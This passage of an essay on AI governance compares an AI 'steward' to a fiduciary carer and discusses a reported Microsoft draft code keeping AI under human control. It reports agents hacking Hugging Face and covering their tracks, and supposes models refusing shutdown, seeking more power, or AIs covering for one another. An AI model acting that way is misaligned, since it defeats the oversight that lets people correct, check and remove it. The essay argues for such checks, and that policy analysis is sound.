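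### Could an AI be a fiduciary?

The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies which hold people's personal data should owe them fiduciary duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, so a company that profits from manipulating its users cannot easily be loyal to them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, extended fiduciary duties to AI. In its procedure, designers first identify whom the system serves and what would be in those people's interests, then build it to serve them loyally and carefully, and auditors can check each step.

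These proposals mostly concern services to particular users, whereas an AI steward would serve people whose interests conflict. Trustees face a small version of this problem when a trust has several beneficiaries, and the law requires trustees to treat them impartially. But impartiality does not determine how much a steward should spend on pensions and how much on schools, so people would have to decide that politically.

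Every check on Ruth needs someone outside her relationship with Daniel who can understand the accounts and remove her. An accountant can follow a bank statement, but perhaps nobody could follow the reasoning behind an AI steward's budget. People could still check the results, just as Daniel's brother can see that £20,000 has gone without knowing anything about investment. Another AI could help to read the accounts, but if the same company had trained both, it might share the steward's faults or cover for it.

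The limits on gifts probably transfer best. An AI steward should need express permission each time it increases its own computing power, budget or authority, or those of the company that built it. A general instruction to look after people should not be enough. This rule would sometimes block a useful expansion, but it is much easier to enforce than a duty to be loyal, because an inspector can count computers. Bonds transfer worst, because a company could set aside money to compensate people for a steward's mistakes, but that money could not restore a lost democracy.

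Durability does not transfer well to AI stewardship either. It makes sense for Daniel because a court can still supervise Ruth after he no longer can. If humanity as a whole became unable to supervise a steward, no court would be left to do it. A steward's authority should therefore shrink as people's ability to check it declines. That authority could not end abruptly, so people would need to arrange in advance who would take over and what the steward could do in the meantime.

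### Microsoft's draft code

Some developers are already trying to keep the power they give to AI revocable. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require Microsoft's own models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to count any breach of the code as a failure. The last rule is meant to stop an AI from doing something dangerous to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to cover their tracks.

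*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes other rules that resemble a fiduciary's duties. Models must keep their reasoning visible, as an agent must keep records. They may not expand their own goals, as an agent may not exceed the scope of a power of attorney. Any AI they delegate work to must follow rules at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down. Without the shutdown requirement, a model could accept its own shutdown while the AIs working for it carried on, just as Ruth could resign after giving her husband the bank card.

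Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet training its models on the code's principles. The company planned to consult the public, release a revised version towards the end of 2026, and use the code to guide model development from 2027. Even then, a model trained to accept shutdown may still refuse, so engineers need a way to turn it off that does not depend on its cooperation.

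The draft also gives "authorised people" the power to shut the model down. Under a power of attorney, the principal can dismiss the agent, and a court can do so if the principal no longer can. A model that obeyed only its maker and the businesses using it would be more like a carer whom only her agency can dismiss. That is reasonable for a product that people can stop using. But if an AI steward ran a country's courts and hospitals, someone representing the people who live there would need to be able to remove it, even if its maker objected.

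### Why good intentions are not enough

Suppose Ruth is honest and needs £8,000 to repair her own roof. She has looked after her father for six years without pay, he always said that family should help one another, and she feels sure he would offer the money if he understood. She might be right, but she would feel just as sure if she were deceiving herself, and Daniel can no longer say no. If she asks a court or an independent lawyer to approve the payment, they can catch an honest mistake before the money is gone.

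A well-meaning steward could reason in the same way about power. It might conclude, perhaps correctly, that it would serve people better if it controlled one more ministry. But a steward that wanted control for its own sake would make the same request. People could not safely tell the two apart by how sincere the request sounded, especially if the steward was very good at explaining itself.

A well-meaning carer or AI steward may also be replaced by one with worse intentions. If Ruth dies, the next agent named in the document normally gets all her authority, and he may be more like Keith. A company can replace a steward's software far more easily than Daniel can find someone to replace his daughter, and the new version would inherit all the powers people had granted because they trusted the old one.
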